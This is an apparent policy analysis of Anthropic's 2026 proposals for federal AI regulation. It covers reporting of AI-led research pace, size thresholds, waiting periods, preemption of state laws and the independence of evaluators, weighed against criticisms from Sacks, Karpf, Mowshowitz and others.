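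Repeating the September measurements could show whether the steps are working. Safety's share of research compute should rise above July's 6%, because a large pretraining run is on hold and over 100 more people are moving to safety work. If it doesn't, the spare compute has probably gone to other capabilities research, as happened at OpenAI when it restricted work on Astra.

### What would a duty to report mean for different developers?

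Congress could go further than Anthropic's proposals by requiring every developer that meets the June framework's size test to report the three September measurements each quarter.

A rival frontier lab such as OpenAI could easily afford this. If the work took a team costing $5 million a year (an invented figure), that would be 1% of revenue for a company earning $500 million and 0.05% for one earning $10 billion. Definitions would be a bigger problem for OpenAI. If Congress copied Anthropic's index, OpenAI would have to start again, because it counts how long its agents work and how often people step in. Anthropic would already have a finished method and months of data. A fair law would let an agency choose the definitions after hearing from all the labs.

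The labs also disagree about who should enforce limits. On the day Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, to be raised only as safeguards are shown to work. But Parekh points out that they named no government role or means of enforcement. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. A lab could support either idea and still refuse to publish how much of its research is led by AI.

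A company below the threshold would not have to report anything. For example, a startup that earns $80 million a year, spends $200 million on research and trains a model with slightly more than 10²⁵ calculations would meet the framework's compute threshold but neither of its financial ones. Fernandez told WIRED that it was hard to imagine a startup reaching the threshold. WIRED replied that a competitive frontier model now costs billions of dollars, so a handful of promising startups arguably could. A startup with no revenue would be covered once it spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

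The spending test makes sense for measuring pace. A company with 30 employees could let AI lead nearly all of its research, but it would still have to pay for computing power. The exemption becomes riskier if dangerous models get cheap to train. Anthropic suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make more sense than one based on compute.

A Chinese developer of open-weight models would be the hardest to hold to a reporting rule. Congress could perhaps make reporting a condition of doing business in the United States, but a developer can publish its weights without selling anything there. *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) reports an argument by Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, that once a developer releases a model's weights, American companies can download the model, modify it and run it on their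 own machines. He gave the example of Cursor, a coding startup that built on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. Cursor could tell a regulator how it uses Kimi, but it would not know how much of the work at Kimi's developer was led by AI.

The waiting period is also hard to apply to open-weight models. A developer can keep its own researchers from using a new model for 90 days, but it can't control what others do once it publishes the weights. To have any effect, the rule would have to delay the release itself.

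If Chinese labs faced no such rule, American labs would lose part of their lead by waiting, and Amodei says that lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. In the example of a new model that doubles the speed of research, each 90-day wait sets a lab back 45 days, so four generations would use up a six-month lead. This is one reason the proposal depends on the rest of Amodei's plan. He wants the US to seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping its controls on technology exports, and he welcomed the White House's steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

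### "Regulatory capture"

On 30 November, Sacks criticized Amodei's plan as regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb", he wrote in a post that VandeHei and Allen quote. He argued that the rules would not work at all for the many small custom models that businesses use.

His main evidence is the compute threshold. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that 10²⁵ calculations is about a hundredth of the amount associated with leading frontier models. Sacks had made the same complaint about the leaked bill in October. He conceded that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but warned that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech,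 Sacks Warns* (2026).

The June framework addresses most of Sacks's objection, because a developer also has to meet one of the two financial tests. A business that adapts a small model for its own use will fall far short of both. Anthropic has also raised the revenue threshold, which Sacks should welcome. The present figure is five times the roughly $100 million a year that Anthropic discussed in 2025. His objection would be much stronger if a later bill dropped the financial tests.

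Raising the compute threshold a hundredfold, to 10²⁷, would exempt most of the Claude models released in 2026, which fell below even California's line of 10²⁶. VandeHei and Allen add that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models too, especially those that people can download and customize.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks wants product liability, rather than a system of government approval, to restrain AI companies. Liability gives a company a reason to be careful without a regulator choosing its methods. But courts usually act after someone has been harmed, and the harm Amodei fears most might be impossible to compensate. Liability also doesn't give the public regular figures. Amodei wants both liability and rules, and Parekh notes that complying with his rules would not shield a company from lawsuits.

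The capture argument is weak against a requirement to report pace metrics, since the companies Sacks wants to protect would mostly be exempt. It is stronger against the choice of metrics, because a rule that fitted only the records Anthropic already keeps would favor Anthropic even if every company could afford to comply.

### Should the industry pace itself?

Karpf, by contrast, wants stronger government and less influence for AI companies over the rules. He believes Amodei is sincere but favors regulation only when it gives Anthropic an advantage, such as a law that makes everyone adopt the tests and audits Anthropic already uses. Karpf also mentions the argument that the Federal Trade Commission could do much more with its existing powers.

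Karpf doubts that embedded evaluators would stay independent. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that an evaluator who sits beside those employees, has the same skills and earns a fifth as much will eventually apply for a job there. An evaluator who earns a similar salary from people invested in Anthropic would also be less independent, in his view. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed in a fraud scandal.

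In June, Anthropic had proposed some protections, including paying evaluators from an industry-wide fund, making them wait before taking a job at a lab, and having an agency assign highly rated evaluators to labs at random. These would help, but only the fund addresses the salary gap, and only if it pays enough. A METR employee did turn down a job at Anthropic, so the temptation to join a lab isn't always decisive.

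The November essay meets Karpf's demand for government force. VandeHei and Allen quote Amodei as saying that the only way to ensure universal compliance is "to mandate it in law". Amodei would also let an agency stop his own company's training runs. Karpf was responding to an earlier plan that left more to the companies.

His objection to companies designing their own regulation still applies. Anthropic wrote the framework, drafted a bill and created the measurements. Lawmakers need its expertise because few people outside the labs know what can be measured. Lawmakers can reduce the risk by having METR, academics and rival labs propose alternatives, and by giving none of them the final say over definitions.

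### Would a federal law override stronger state laws?

Mowshowitz's central complaint about the leaked federal bill was that it would preempt (override) too many state laws on the same subject in return for too little. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he judged it not clearly better than passing nothing, given how much state law would disappear.

Cimino replied that Anthropic had said since 2024 that Congress should override state laws on AI safety only in exchange for a very strong federal standard. The draft let states keep their laws on child protection and whistleblowers, and preserved liability under state common law. Cimino promised to make it clearer that states could also set standards for independent evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut down a model. Mowshowitz considered this an improvement but still unacceptable, because he did not think the proposed federal standard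 was very strong.

Part of that judgment concerned the power to block a model. Under the draft, the Department of Commerce would ask a federal court to block it, supported by an independent evaluator's assessment. Cimino wanted a standard of proof high enough to prevent abuse, and compared the power to emergency action on workplace safety. Mowshowitz argued that mistakes with frontier AI may be impossible to undo, so the government should be able to take a model down before defending the decision in court. He also pointed out that the lab would choose the evaluator, who would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the lab. Assigning evaluators at random, as Anthropic had suggested in June, would help with that problem.

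In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) wants more preemption. Writing about a framework by Senator Maria Cantwell, he argues that a federal law is worth having only if it replaces the costly and confusing patchwork of state rules. This concern is reasonable when state requirements conflict, but California and New York currently require much the same documents.

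Anthropic's June framework would let Congress preempt state rules on testing and "closely related reporting obligations". If Congress did so without requiring pace metrics itself, a lab could argue that New York could no longer require them. Anthropic wanted courts to resolve such doubts in favor of the states, but a lawsuit could last through several generations of models.

By November Amodei's position was easier to defend. He wrote that federal law should mainly set minimum requirements, leaving states free to go further in most areas. A state could then test a reporting rule while Congress debated. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, and Parekh expects Senate Democrats to propose a comprehensive AI bill, though it would need President Trump's signature.

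Anthropic's proposals are vague about measurement, and so is OpenAI's rival framework. Khan found that OpenAI's framework specified preemption in much more detail than the measurement methods and threshold definitions that the rest of it depended on. A deal that settles what states may not do but leaves measurement for later would suit the labs much better than the public.

### Does Anthropic profit from its own rules?

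Karpf said in September that Amodei was not worried enough about AI to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the company's shares began trading on 19 November after a record offering that raised $81 billion.

A day earlier, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", according to The Next Web. The signatories, who included Judea Pearl and Max Tegmark, objected that Anthropic warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited Anthropic's February decision to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. The statement was about Anthropic's conduct rather than its proposed laws, but it gives people a reason to ask what the company wants from those laws.

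Anthropic could gain in several ways. It already does much of what the rules would require, so its rivals would have more to change. Customers and investors may trust a company that asks for regulation. A slowdown could also preserve its lead, though a capability ceiling would erode it.

Anthropic's shares rose almost 16% on the day of the November announcement and closed at $106.45, compared with an offering price of $83. Radar Digital notes that a recovery in technology stocks and Anthropic's inclusion in major share indexes also contributed, so the rise doesn't show that investors expected the rules to be profitable.

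Amodei had answered similar criticism in an October reply to Nathan Calvin. He listed decisions that he said had cost Anthropic money, including support for SB 53 when regulation was unpopular, strict safeguards against biological weapons, and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. He conceded that Anthropic could have handled the draft bill better, but defended the change to its pause commitments as necessary flexibility. Mowshowitz accepts that these decisions were costly and doesn't suspect a scheme behind them, though he thinks other considerations compelled Anthropic to make several of them.

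In November Amodei added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that no one could build AI safely. Only Anthropic would judge whether that condition had been met, so the promise won't persuade many critics. The six-week delay is better evidence, because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart and it gives rivals time to catch up.

A law can benefit both Anthropic and everyone else, so the company's motives don't determine whether Congress should pass it, but they are a reason to look at what Anthropic leaves out. Anthropic could address much of the suspicion by asking Congress to require the September measurements and let an agency define them, even if the new definitions made the company look worse.
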